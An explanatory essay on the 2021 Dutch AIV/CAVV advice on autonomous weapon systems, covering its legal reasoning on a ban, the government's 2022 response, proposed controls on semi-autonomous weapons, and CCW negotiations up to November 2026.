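# The 2021 Dutch advice on autonomous weapons: "The Importance of Regulation and Investment"

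## What is the 2021 advice, and what did it change from 2015?

An autonomous weapon system finds and attacks targets by itself once people have activated it. On 3 December 2021 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV and the CAVV, published a joint report on these weapons. They urged the government to seek an explicit international ban on those that operate without human control, press for tighter rules on the rest, and invest in the permitted kind, since China, Russia and others were already doing so. The advisers call this combination of regulation and investment their "two-track approach". The English edition, *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment*, is dated 11 April 2022.

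The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) is an independent body that advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, including defence and development cooperation. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) does the same for international law. They had written about autonomous weapons together once before, in October 2015. For the new report they formed a joint committee of eight, led by Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant general and AIV member. The vice-chair was Larissa van den Herik, the law professor who chaired the CAVV. She and another member, Bibi van Ginkel, had also sat on the 2015 committee. The new committee consulted 21 experts, compared with four in 2015, including people from the defence ministry, military intelligence, NATO, universities and the peace organisation PAX.

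The ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested the report on 30 June 2020 and put nine questions to the advisers. They asked about the state of international developments, concepts and agreements, and sought guidance on military strategy and arms control. They also asked how far governments still control the technology and what risks would follow if terrorist groups used it. The report discusses issues that cut across the questions instead of answering them one by one. The government wanted help with its position for the end of 2021, when the treaty forum in which states discuss these weapons was due to hold its five-yearly review conference. But the advice came out in the same month as the conference, and the government replied to it only in June 2022.

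### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no rule specifically about autonomous weapons, but it imposes three general duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Nearly every argument in the advice is based on these duties.

Distinction means telling military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An attacker may target a fighter who shoots at troops, but not a wedding guest who fires a gun in the air. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Destroying one parked army lorry cannot justify bringing down the block of flats beside it. Precaution requires attackers to keep checking the target, to choose a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, and to warn them where possible. If a school bus pulls up next to the target and the expected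 harm becomes excessive, the commander must call off the strike.

Lawyers judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available at the time. The advisers doubt that a machine can make this judgment, because it is partly subjective and depends heavily on the situation.

Non-governmental organisations introduced the newer term "meaningful human control" and governments later adopted it, but states have never agreed on a definition. The advisers use it to mean sufficient and effective control by people who understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. A soldier who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, does not have such control.

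The forum is the CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention contains only general provisions, and the restrictions are in five protocols, which cover blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, among others. States can add protocols only by consensus, so a single state can block one. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts, as the Dutch government (2022) noted in its reply to the advice.

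### The advice of 2015

The earlier report, the AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), mostly covered the following ten years. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets without human help. The targets must match criteria that people set beforehand, and the attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Only autonomy in selecting and engaging targets counts, so an aircraft is not an autonomous weapon just because it refuels itself in mid-air.

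They fitted the definition into a vocabulary that was common at the time, in which the "loop" is the process of deciding what to attack:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon engages targets that a person has selected, as guided munitions have done for decades.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon picks individual targets itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The Goalkeeper, a gun system that protects Dutch frigates against incoming missiles, works this way.
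- With a human **out of the loop**, nobody can halt the attack after activation.

Only "out of the loop" weapons met the definition, and few existed. The main example was the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks enemy radar installations it finds there. Its operators know what type of target it will hit but not which radar.

Most of the 2015 conclusions rest on a further distinction between a narrow loop and a wider one. The narrow loop is the weapon's own selection and engagement of a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and fix the area and duration of the attack. The Harpy has no person in the narrow loop, but in the wider loop a commander has decided to launch it over a particular area at a particular time. On this view, people still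 make the decision to use force, but they make it earlier, so responsibility lies with the commander who deploys the weapon and perhaps the soldier who activates it.

The advisers reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon that would place people "beyond the wider loop". It would act on rules it had learned or made for itself and carry out the entire targeting process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place. They thought such a weapon unlikely within the next few decades and could not see why a state would want one. But they took seriously the possibility that growing complexity would gradually erode human control, and held that nobody should use a weapon over which people had lost meaningful control.

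Because they expected humans to remain in the wider loop, the AIV and CAVV saw little need for new law in 2015. In their view, autonomous weapons did not by definition belong to any prohibited category. Using them would generally be lawful in places such as the high seas or thinly populated areas, but often hard to justify where civilians live. They thought meaningful human control already followed as a standard from existing law and practice, and that states needed an interpretative guide.

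The advisers rejected a moratorium on the same reasoning. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed in 2013 that states suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework. The advisers called this inexpedient, because people would remain in the wider loop for at least ten years and existing law was adequate. They also called it unfeasible. Much of the technology came from civilian industry, and the lack of an agreed definition raised the question "a moratorium on what?" Verification also looked hopeless, because inspectors would have little to detect in software that also runs in civilian products, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium or uranium. Finally, only five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) had indicated support for a moratorium or a ban at the CCW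 meeting of April 2015.

The advisers acknowledged that progress in AI and robotics might overturn this judgement, and told the government to review the report's relevance in five years. The June 2020 request came almost exactly on schedule.

### Pressure from parliament

In April 2019 the House of Representatives adopted a motion by Sven Koopmans, a member for the liberal-conservative VVD. The motion called on the government to work with like-minded countries towards a binding instrument, as far-reaching and widely supported as possible, to control "new potential weapons of mass destruction". It also condemned the development and deployment of autonomous weapons, implying that they might become weapons of mass destruction.

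Salima Belhaj, of the social-liberal D66, followed with her own policy proposal on 31 May 2021, while the joint committee was at work. She wanted an international treaty that would secure meaningful human control and ban fully autonomous weapons. She also argued that the Netherlands should stop investing in technology that makes such weapons possible, and that the government should spell out the division of tasks between people and machines.

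The AIV and CAVV thought parliament was right to worry about the lack of explicit rules, but criticised both initiatives for not clearly separating fully autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. The motion in particular leaves unclear which weapons it condemns. This criticism applies more to Koopmans's motion than to Belhaj's proposal, which names both kinds in its subtitle and asks for a ban on only one. The advisers also agreed with Belhaj that the Netherlands should encourage states to write into national law the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

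### What changed in 2021

The advisers describe their call for a ban as the most important difference from 2015, when they listed practical objections to "a moratorium or a ban". In 2021 they wanted the Netherlands to speak out for an explicit prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and to seek a new CCW protocol containing it. Their legal argument is that existing law already forbids such weapons by implication, because the weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precaution on their own.

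The AIV and CAVV attribute the change to developments since 2015 rather than to any new rule of law. States and non-state groups had greatly expanded their activity and investment, rivalry between the great powers had sharpened, and willingness to cooperate on regulation had declined. The advisers concede that consensus had become less likely, which could be a reason to expect less from a treaty, but they conclude that it is a reason for the Netherlands to be more outspoken.

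The 2021 advice distinguishes fully autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons more sharply than the 2015 advice did, because a ban on one class of weapon needs a boundary. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon has autonomous functions but can remain under meaningful human control. The advisers also dropped the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which they thought had not helped the international talks. They replaced them with a five-level scale of autonomy devised by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and developed further by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. The old terms correspond roughly to the new levels as follows.

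| Level | Who selects and who attacks | Nearest term of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | In the loop |
| 2 | The system suggests targets; a person chooses among them. | In the loop |
| 3 | The system selects a target; a person must approve it before the attack. | In the loop |
| 4 | The system selects and attacks; a person supervises and can override or abort. | On the loop |
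| 5 | The system selects and attacks according to mission goals that people set at planning or activation, with no human involvement afterwards. | Out of the loop |

The advisers treat level 5 as full autonomy, and therefore as illegal, and say that the other four levels retain some form of meaningful human control. The scale draws finer distinctions than the 2015 terms where people are closely involved, but it loses a distinction at the other end. The 2015 advice separated weapons that nobody could recall from weapons that set their own objectives, whereas level 5 could include both. Looking back, the advisers even recalled their old terms as "in", "on" and "beyond the loop", which blurs the distinction between the Harpy and a weapon that did not exist.

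Under the 2015 description, the Harpy belongs at level 5, because people set the area and the type of target and then take no further part. Yet in 2021 the AIV and CAVV list it as partially autonomous, because they also borrow a category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, which reserves full autonomy for systems that are entirely self-guided and self-learning. A weapon that cannot rewrite its own criteria does not qualify. The advice therefore contains two boundaries, one at the absence of further human involvement and one at self-learning, and the Harpy, which is already in service, lies between them. A ban at level 5 would cover it, but a ban based on the French definition would not.

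The 2021 advice added proposals for semi-autonomous weapons. It described how designers, buyers, politicians and commanders should each secure human control at their own stage of a weapon's life, and suggested limits that depend on factors such as the target, the area and the duration of use. The advisers still recommended a guide to existing law, which they had thought sufficient in 2015, but they now also wanted further regulation, possibly in the same protocol as the ban. They still described this regulation as making existing rules more specific.

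The 2021 advice also gave ethics a larger place in the organisations that make the decisions. The 2015 advice had called for ethics training for soldiers and for "morally responsible engineering", but had concluded that ethical issues would cause no serious problems as long as people kept meaningful control. The 2021 advice called for an ethical framework to be in place before decisions arise, so that ministers and senior officials can show how they came to develop, buy or use a weapon. This makes them accountable for how they reach a decision as well as for its legality.

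### What stayed the same

The AIV and CAVV kept the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, including the clause about an attack that nobody can stop. That clause fits poorly with the rest of the new report, which mostly concerns weapons at level 4 or below. A supervisor can halt a level 4 weapon, so it does not meet the definition.

The advisers also present their legal analysis as unchanged, but it goes somewhat further than in 2015. The 2021 advice says that human control is essential for compliance with the three duties and that full autonomy "remains incompatible" with the law. In 2015 they had written that autonomous weapons *should* not be used without meaningful human control, and had called it a hypothetical exercise to discuss whether machines might one day apply the law themselves. The 2021 position that a whole class of weapon is already illegal is firmer, and it covers more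 weapons because the class has grown.

The 2021 advice, like that of 2015, did not support a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. About 30 countries were calling for one by 2021, up from five in 2015, but the advisers still judged the support too small. They also repeated their other reasons from 2015. Halting civilian technology to prevent its military use is complicated, if not impossible, and states would have to agree on which category of weapon to suspend. Even the 30 countries were unsure whether they meant to include semi-autonomous weapons.

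These reasons against a moratorium also count against a ban. A ban needs an agreed category just as much, and the one the advisers propose covers development as well as use, so it faces the same problem with civilian research. Their best answer is that a moratorium would suspend activities that may be lawful, while the ban would only spell out what the law already forbids. This answer is reasonable for use on the battlefield but weaker for development, when an engineer may be working on software with many peaceful applications and there is no weapon yet to judge.

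Much of the revision rested on events outside the field of law, so the advisers asked the government to keep watching such events. Recommendation 1 calls for constant political, diplomatic, technical and financial attention to autonomous weapons, and for further regulation. The Dutch government accepted it in June 2022 and said it would work for regulation "where possible and opportune". In much of its answer, the government described work already under way, such as multi-year research programmes and experiments that test autonomous weapons within legal and ethical limits.

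In Recommendation 10, the advisers ask for another update "in good time" and for an evaluation of whether the commitment to international regulation is producing results in practice. They set no term for this, whereas in 2015 they had specified five years. The government promised to request an update at the next key moment, which lets it choose the date.

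## Which weapons should be banned, and has a ban followed?

Recommendation 2 of the 2021 advice asks the Netherlands to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government accepted this recommendation in 2022, but no ban existed at the end of 2026. In November 2026, the CCW states agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. States still disagree about which weapons a ban should cover, and the advice is also unclear on this.

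### The argument in steps

The AIV and CAVV derive the ban from law that already exists. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Distinction, proportionality and precaution require someone to judge each attack in its own circumstances and to weigh military necessity against humanity.
2. Fully autonomous weapons are "not (yet)" able to make this judgement, especially in combat, where the situation keeps changing.
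3. No person controls a fully autonomous weapon, so no person makes the judgement either.
4. Any use of such a weapon therefore already breaks the law, and states should write this down in a new protocol to the CCW or the Geneva Conventions.

The advisers also write that existing law does not explicitly prohibit these weapons and contains no absolute prohibition on autonomous weapons. Both statements are compatible with the argument. The three duties set conditions for attacks, so a weapon that could never meet those conditions would be unlawful even if no treaty mentioned it. An explicit prohibition would name the weapon, as the CCW protocol on blinding lasers does. The advisers think semi-autonomous weapons can meet the conditions, which is why there is no absolute prohibition on all autonomous weapons.

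It is hard, though, to show that a weapon could never meet the conditions. Suppose a navy releases a weapon over a stretch of ocean for half an hour to attack any warship of a certain class. The commander has checked that no civilian ships are near, and nobody can recall the weapon after launch. The commander has arguably carried out all three duties in advance, even though the weapon itself carries out none of them. The advisers accepted this kind of reasoning in 2015.

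People may still control a weapon that nobody steers after activation, so ruling it out everywhere requires a further premise, that a person must be able to judge during the attack as well as before it. "The Importance of Regulation and Investment" does not argue for this premise, which is the biggest gap in its argument. It even states that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making people should exercise control, which favours the commander in the example.

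### If machines improve

The word "(yet)" raises a different problem. If these weapons are unlawful because machines judge badly, the prohibition ends once their judgment is good enough. The advisers think it unlikely that algorithms will ever balance humanity against military necessity, because the balance depends on context and chiefly on ethical considerations. But this is a forecast about technology, which is a weak basis for a permanent rule.

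The government's reply to the advice contains a better basis. The foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), point out that humanitarian law places the three duties on the individual who plans, authorises or carries out an attack. Improving the machine does not change who has those duties. This does not forbid commanders to rely on a machine that has proved dependable, as they already rely on guided missiles, and it leaves open how much of the judgement a person may hand over.

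The advisers also mention the Martens Clause, a principle of customary law that protects civilians and combatants through "the principles of humanity and the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. They say it plays a role in assessing autonomous weapons, but do not base the ban on it. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes, could argue from this clause. States would first have to agree, though, on what the public conscience requires.

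Without a protocol, a state could review an improved weapon in ten years, conclude that it now meets the conditions, and put it into service. A written ban would stay in force until its parties changed it. It would also cover development, which the three duties do not, because they govern attacks and building a prototype is not an attack. The protocol would therefore add to existing law, although the advisers present it as only making that law explicit. Supporters of a ban would welcome these additions, but a state that expects its machines to improve has a reason to refuse.

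### Testing the line on real weapons

The advisers define full autonomy in two ways, which lead to different bans. The broad definition covers any weapon that operates without human involvement, and the narrower one covers only those that also learn by themselves. The legal chapter concludes that using fully autonomous weapons is unlawful, but there the advisers mean the narrower class, while Recommendation 2 is not limited to it. The definition used determines whether a ban would affect any existing weapons, because current systems, as the advisers note, learn by themselves only to a limited degree.

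| Weapon | Ban on weapons without human involvement | Ban only on those that also learn their own rules | The advisers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that people control remotely | Outside | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| Goalkeeper, a naval gun against incoming missiles | Outside, as long as someone supervises it | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | Inside if it fires without supervision | Outside | Both "lethal autonomous" and semi-autonomous |
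| Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars | Inside | Outside | Semi-autonomous |

The Harpy is the hardest case for the advisers. They count it as semi-autonomous under a French category that also requires human intervention before a weapon can start using lethal force. Yet they describe it as a munition that autonomously detects and engages targets in their account of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where it was part of Azerbaijan's arsenal.

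The two descriptions are consistent only if launching the weapon counts as the human intervention. But people also activate weapons at level 5 of the autonomy scale. If activation were enough, these weapons would be semi-autonomous too, and the ban would apply only to weapons that start fighting without a person activating them.

There may be practical reasons to treat the Harpy leniently, since a machine can recognise a radar signal more easily than a fighter in a crowd. But recognising the radar settles only the question of distinction. If the radar stands beside a hospital, someone still has to judge proportionality, and the operators do not know beforehand which radar the munition will hit. The same question extends to several other weapons that the advisers put in this category, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone and American bombs that detect targets independently.

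South Korea uses the SGR-A1 gun to help guard the demilitarised zone on its border with the North. It can identify an intruder, issue a spoken warning, recognise gestures of surrender and fire a machine gun with a range of up to 800 metres. The advisers present it as a well-known example of a *lethal autonomous weapon system*, a term they reserve for fully autonomous weapons, but their glossary lists it as semi-autonomous. In a footnote, Hoekstra and Ollongren objected to restricting the term in this way, because in international discussions it does not necessarily imply full autonomy. If the ministers are right, both labels can be true, but neither is enough to determine whether a ban would cover the gun.

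A gun's level of autonomy depends on how soldiers operate it. If a guard must approve each target, the gun is at level 3. If a guard only watches and can stop it, it is at level 4, and if it fires with nobody watching, it is at level 5. The hardware could be the same in all three cases, so an inspector could not tell from the gun alone whether its owner was complying with a ban.

The gun's ability to recognise surrender is a small part of the legal judgement that the advisers think machines cannot make. It may well recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises both hands, but it is less clear how it would respond to a wounded person who cannot move.

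### The government accepts the recommendation

The Dutch government accepted the legal argument against fully autonomous weapons before it agreed that the argument called for any action. In a written parliamentary exchange (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021), the Christian Democrat member Boswijk asked whether the Netherlands could at least call for formal negotiations at the CCW review conference that December. Kamp, the defence minister, answered on 10 December, two days after receiving the new advice. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons were "de facto" already banned, because nobody could use them in accordance with international law.

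Kamp nevertheless considered existing law sufficient for now. He saw little point in calling for new legal instruments while states disagreed about core concepts such as meaningful human control. He based this position largely on the 2015 advice and said the government would reconsider it in light of the 2021 advice, but the Netherlands went to the review conference with its position unchanged.

On 17 June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren adopted Recommendation 2 "in full". They sorted the states in the debate into four groups:

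- those that find existing law adequate and want no further measures;
- those that want to clarify the law but are not ready to embrace a ban or new obligations;
- those that want to ban some weapons, for example fully autonomous ones, and set obligations for the rest;
- those that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and impose far-reaching obligations on the others.

The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that only wanted clarification. Its new position matches that of the states seeking a limited ban. The disagreement over concepts that Kamp had mentioned remained. The ministers acknowledged that states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon or on the need for a ban, but no longer treated this as a reason to wait.

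Their reservations were that the definition must not be so broad that it covers the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air defence system, which they called vital to national security, or so narrow that the ban has no practical effect. The narrower of the advisers' two definitions would ban almost nothing in use today. The broader one would exempt the Goalkeeper only if a supervisor's power to stop it counts as human involvement, and the supervisor may have very little time to act when the target is a fast missile.

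The ministers also wanted every state that is actively developing autonomous weapons to join the ban. Their participation would make the ban more effective, but requiring it gives the states least interested in a ban great influence over whether one is adopted. The ministers also said that the Dutch armed forces and their allies had to remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that adversaries might use or already have. This is hard to reconcile with the advisers' proposal to prohibit development as well as use. A treaty could resolve the conflict with an exception for defensive research, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for protective work, but states would then have to distinguish defensive research from ordinary weapons development.

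By 2023 the government described its aim differently. In Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2023), another written exchange, the D66 member Hammelburg asked what the ministers were doing to achieve the ban they had accepted. The ministers replied that states should explicitly ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law and regulate all others.

This is the two-tier approach, and it avoids the dispute over where full autonomy begins. But it risks being circular, because a treaty that bans unlawful weapons changes little for a government convinced that its own weapons are lawful. To have any effect, the treaty would need to specify which features make a weapon unlawful, and that would reopen the dispute over definitions.

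### PAX and the choice of forum

The peace organisation PAX had warned the Dutch government that humanitarian law was too general to regulate new weapons. It feared machines that make life-or-death decisions beyond human control. The AIV and CAVV also conclude that the rules are too general, which makes it harder for them to argue that those rules already forbid a whole class of new weapons. PAX's case for a treaty is simpler, because it depends only on the claim that the present rules leave too much open, whatever they already forbid.

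According to Hoekstra and Ollongren, a growing number of states and civil society organisations wanted to leave the CCW and negotiate that rule elsewhere, because CCW decisions require consensus. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had successfully taken that route. The ministers preferred to stay in the CCW, where all the relevant states take part, because they doubted that a treaty without the major military powers could be effective.

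The ministers also thought the CCW could still make progress. Its members had endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 and had since agreed on the need to preserve human judgement when using autonomous weapons. In 2023 the ministers added that support for negotiations outside the CCW was limited.

The precedents are inconclusive. The United States, Russia and China did not join the mine treaty or the cluster munition treaty, which supports the ministers' doubt. But the states that did join have had binding rules for years, while the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

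### The talks from 2021 to 2026

The review conference of December 2021 did little more than extend the Group of Governmental Experts for another year. In 2023 the CCW states gave the group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands, as chair, has led this work since 2024 using a "rolling text", a draft it revised and brought back to successive sessions.

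Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 countries took that view.

In early September 2026 the group reached consensus on a document that could lead to international rules. The Netherlands called this a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who follows the talks in a newsletter and favours a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had greatly weakened the document. Both descriptions may be fair, since the chair had obtained a text that every state could accept, but states that oppose binding rules had helped decide its contents.

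The next decision was whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations and producing a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Netherlands did not sponsor the proposal. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee of the review conference, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

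On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Such a majority is enough to pass a resolution in the General Assembly. In the CCW, any one of these opponents except North Korea, which is not a party, could block a decision.

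The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Halfway through, the campaign coalition behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces how the proposed mandate weakened over the final days:

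- The talks began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported.
- By Thursday evening, states had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised that it would be binding.
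- Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The president of the conference, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should take place over the next two years, and he expected it to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This is the same two-tier approach, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions.

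The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the outcome as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In Recommendation 2, the advisers wanted a protocol with an explicit ban, but the CCW states have promised neither. If the talks produce a text, making it a binding protocol will again require consensus.

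Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. The Netherlands stayed with the CCW because the military powers take part in it. They still do, but in November their participation did not bring them closer to accepting binding rules. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could probably come sooner, though it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they chose to join.

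## What rules should apply to weapons that stay under human control?

Even a broad ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave many weapons with autonomous functions legal. The AIV and CAVV want states to regulate these semi-autonomous weapons on the basis of meaningful human control. They propose five criteria for deciding how much autonomy a weapon may have in a given situation and describe what designers, buyers and commanders should each do to keep it under control. In 2022 the Dutch government accepted the criteria as a basis for regulation but declined to adopt a definition of meaningful human control.

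### From principles to criteria

Under the eleven Guiding Principles that the CCW states endorsed in 2019, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. States should review new weapons and take account of the risk that terrorists acquire them. States should also avoid attributing human characteristics to autonomous weapons.

The AIV and CAVV object that the principles contain no real rules and no core standard for human control. One principle, for example, allows the interaction between people and machines to take various forms as long as it complies with the law. A commander could not use this to decide whether a weapon may search a village for two hours. The advisers cite the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which also found the principles unclear about what humanitarian law requires, permits or prohibits.

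"The Importance of Regulation and Investment" recommends that the Netherlands take a more active role in developing international rules (Recommendation 3) and keep meaningful human control as the basis (Recommendation 5). The protocol it proposes could also settle who is liable for harm, and states could draw up codes of conduct for companies and armed forces.

The five criteria come largely from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In a position paper that the advisers used, the ICRC (2021) called for binding limits on the targets, duration, area and circumstances of autonomous attacks, and for effective human supervision.

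### The criteria in two cases

Suppose a frigate far from any shipping lane switches on an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles, and an army sends a loitering munition to look for enemy vehicles in a town. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target to attack. The criteria lead to very different levels of control for these two uses.

*Type of target.* The advisers consider far-reaching autonomy potentially acceptable for systems that only stop incoming projectiles. A missile has no civilian use and nobody inside it, so the gun needs less control than the munition, which attacks vehicles that probably have people in them. The type of vehicle also matters. A tank is a military object whoever drives it, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers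 and could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Far-reaching autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time, because conditions change and civilians may enter the area. The gun destroys a missile within seconds, but the crew may leave it on for hours, and a civilian aircraft could come within range at any point. Two hours over the town is long enough for the enemy vehicles to leave and the school day to end, so the munition should search only briefly and then return or disable itself.

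The weapon's geographical scope must be small and its targets clearly defined. The gun's range limits the area it can hit. A commander could confine the munition to one industrial estate that scouts have just observed, but could not check a whole town in the same way.

The advisers want less autonomy where many civilians are present, and accept more where the armed forces can keep civilians out. A navy can keep them out on the open sea, but the same weapon needs closer supervision in a busy strait, and an army can hardly clear a town. The advisers also accept more autonomy where no opponent is present to disrupt the weapon or its communications, though this will rarely be the case in an attack.

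*Human-machine interaction.* Users must understand what the weapon will do, and it must switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds the planned time or area. Operators should be able to watch from a distance and intervene, especially when the weapon may kill people. The frigate's crew can turn off the gun but may have no time to assess each missile, so their most important decision is whether to switch it on. The munition's operator needs a working video link, which the enemy will try to jam. Being able to keep attacking without communications is one of the main military advantages of autonomy, and the army loses it if the munition has to stop when the link fails. But if the munition may continue, nobody can call off an attack when civilians appear.

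Taken together, the criteria would let the gun fire under general supervision but would probably require a person to approve each of the munition's strikes. The advisers do not draw this conclusion themselves. They leave open whether an operator must expressly permit an attack or only be able to block it, and they set no maximum time or area. Their criteria show when control should be tighter but not how tight it must be, so their own objection to the Guiding Principles also applies to the criteria, though less strongly.

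The ICRC would give a firmer answer in the second case. It wants to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians and to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Under those limits, the munition could attack in the town only if a person chose each target, and the ICRC would then no longer count it as an autonomous weapon.

Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted Recommendations 3 and 5 and called the criteria a good basis for regulation. They did not adopt a definition of meaningful human control because the control a weapon needs depends on the operational context. This is not a very strong reason, since what counts as a proportionate attack also varies with the context, but the law still has a general standard for it. The ministers could have adopted the advisers' standard, that people must understand enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and let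 the practical measures vary.

In its *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, sent to the United Nations in April 2024, the Netherlands turned the criteria into a list of possible measures. States could limit the number and type of targets and the time and area of use, and could require testing, training and an intuitive interface. The submission contains no fixed set of measures for all weapons. Under the submission, a weapon still counts as autonomous if the human input it needs after activation is "merely nominal", as when a soldier approves every target without looking.

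### Control before the attack

Someone has to build most of these limits into the weapon long before a battle. The advisers think it reasonable to assume that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people should exercise control. At their request the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, worked this out in a model with three stages:

- During **development**, programmers write and test the software, and designers shape the interface so that people can keep control. A state that develops the weapon also reviews whether it is lawful.
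- At **procurement**, the buyer tests and certifies the weapon, reviews its legality and checks that the design allows for human control.
- During **deployment**, commanders decide how to use the weapon and operators carry out those decisions. They need a way to override it, and must keep checking that it works lawfully.

The advisers also see a role for politicians. When the Dutch government sends troops abroad, it usually informs parliament in an "Article 100 letter". The advisers want these letters to say more about autonomous weapons, and suggest that a political decision could restrict a weapon to defensive use or to use at sea. In July 2021, the government had already told parliament that human control covers the wider targeting process as well as target selection.

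Early control is seriously limited because people know less at that point. A programmer can make the munition shut down after thirty minutes but cannot know whether a family will be sheltering beside its target. According to the ICRC, instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Early control should therefore supplement later control. If it could replace later control, a well-designed weapon would need no supervision, and the advisers would have little reason to ban full autonomy.

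Control at the procurement stage is also harder when another country designs the weapon. In 2026 members of parliament asked what the Netherlands would do if the AI in the American CCA programme, which is developing uncrewed combat aircraft, did not meet Dutch or European standards. The Dutch government answered that the software has an open architecture, so the defence ministry could still develop its own with Dutch and European partners. This would give the Netherlands real influence only if it paid for the work and the resulting software could be used in the American system.

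Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An operator who has approved fifty correct targets may approve the next one without checking it. The advisers want designers to reduce this bias, possibly with a built-in tool that helps operators make an informed decision. They give no evidence that such a tool works, and it would not help an operator who has only three seconds to decide.

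The main legal check before deployment is the review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. States party to the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In Recommendation 4, the advisers ask the Netherlands to urge other states to carry out these reviews or write them into national law. They suggest that legislation could also require states to publish the reviews. Other states could then learn from them, and openness might increase public support.

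The government accepted this recommendation only in part. Hoekstra and Ollongren promised to keep encouraging reviews, but wanted each state to decide whether it needed legislation. They rejected a duty to publish the results in full because this could reveal state secrets and confidential business information. A duty to publish a summary might have met this objection, and elsewhere in the advice the AIV and CAVV ask only for "some kind of insight" into the results.

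The Netherlands has a committee for these reviews, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW), which publishes its advice with sensitive details left out. The AIV and CAVV wanted it to coordinate consultations with companies and research institutes as well. The ministers declined, saying this would obscure its legal task. Their concern seems reasonable, because a committee that helps companies plan a weapon may find it harder to reject the weapon later. The ministers did promise to explore giving the committee a basis in law.

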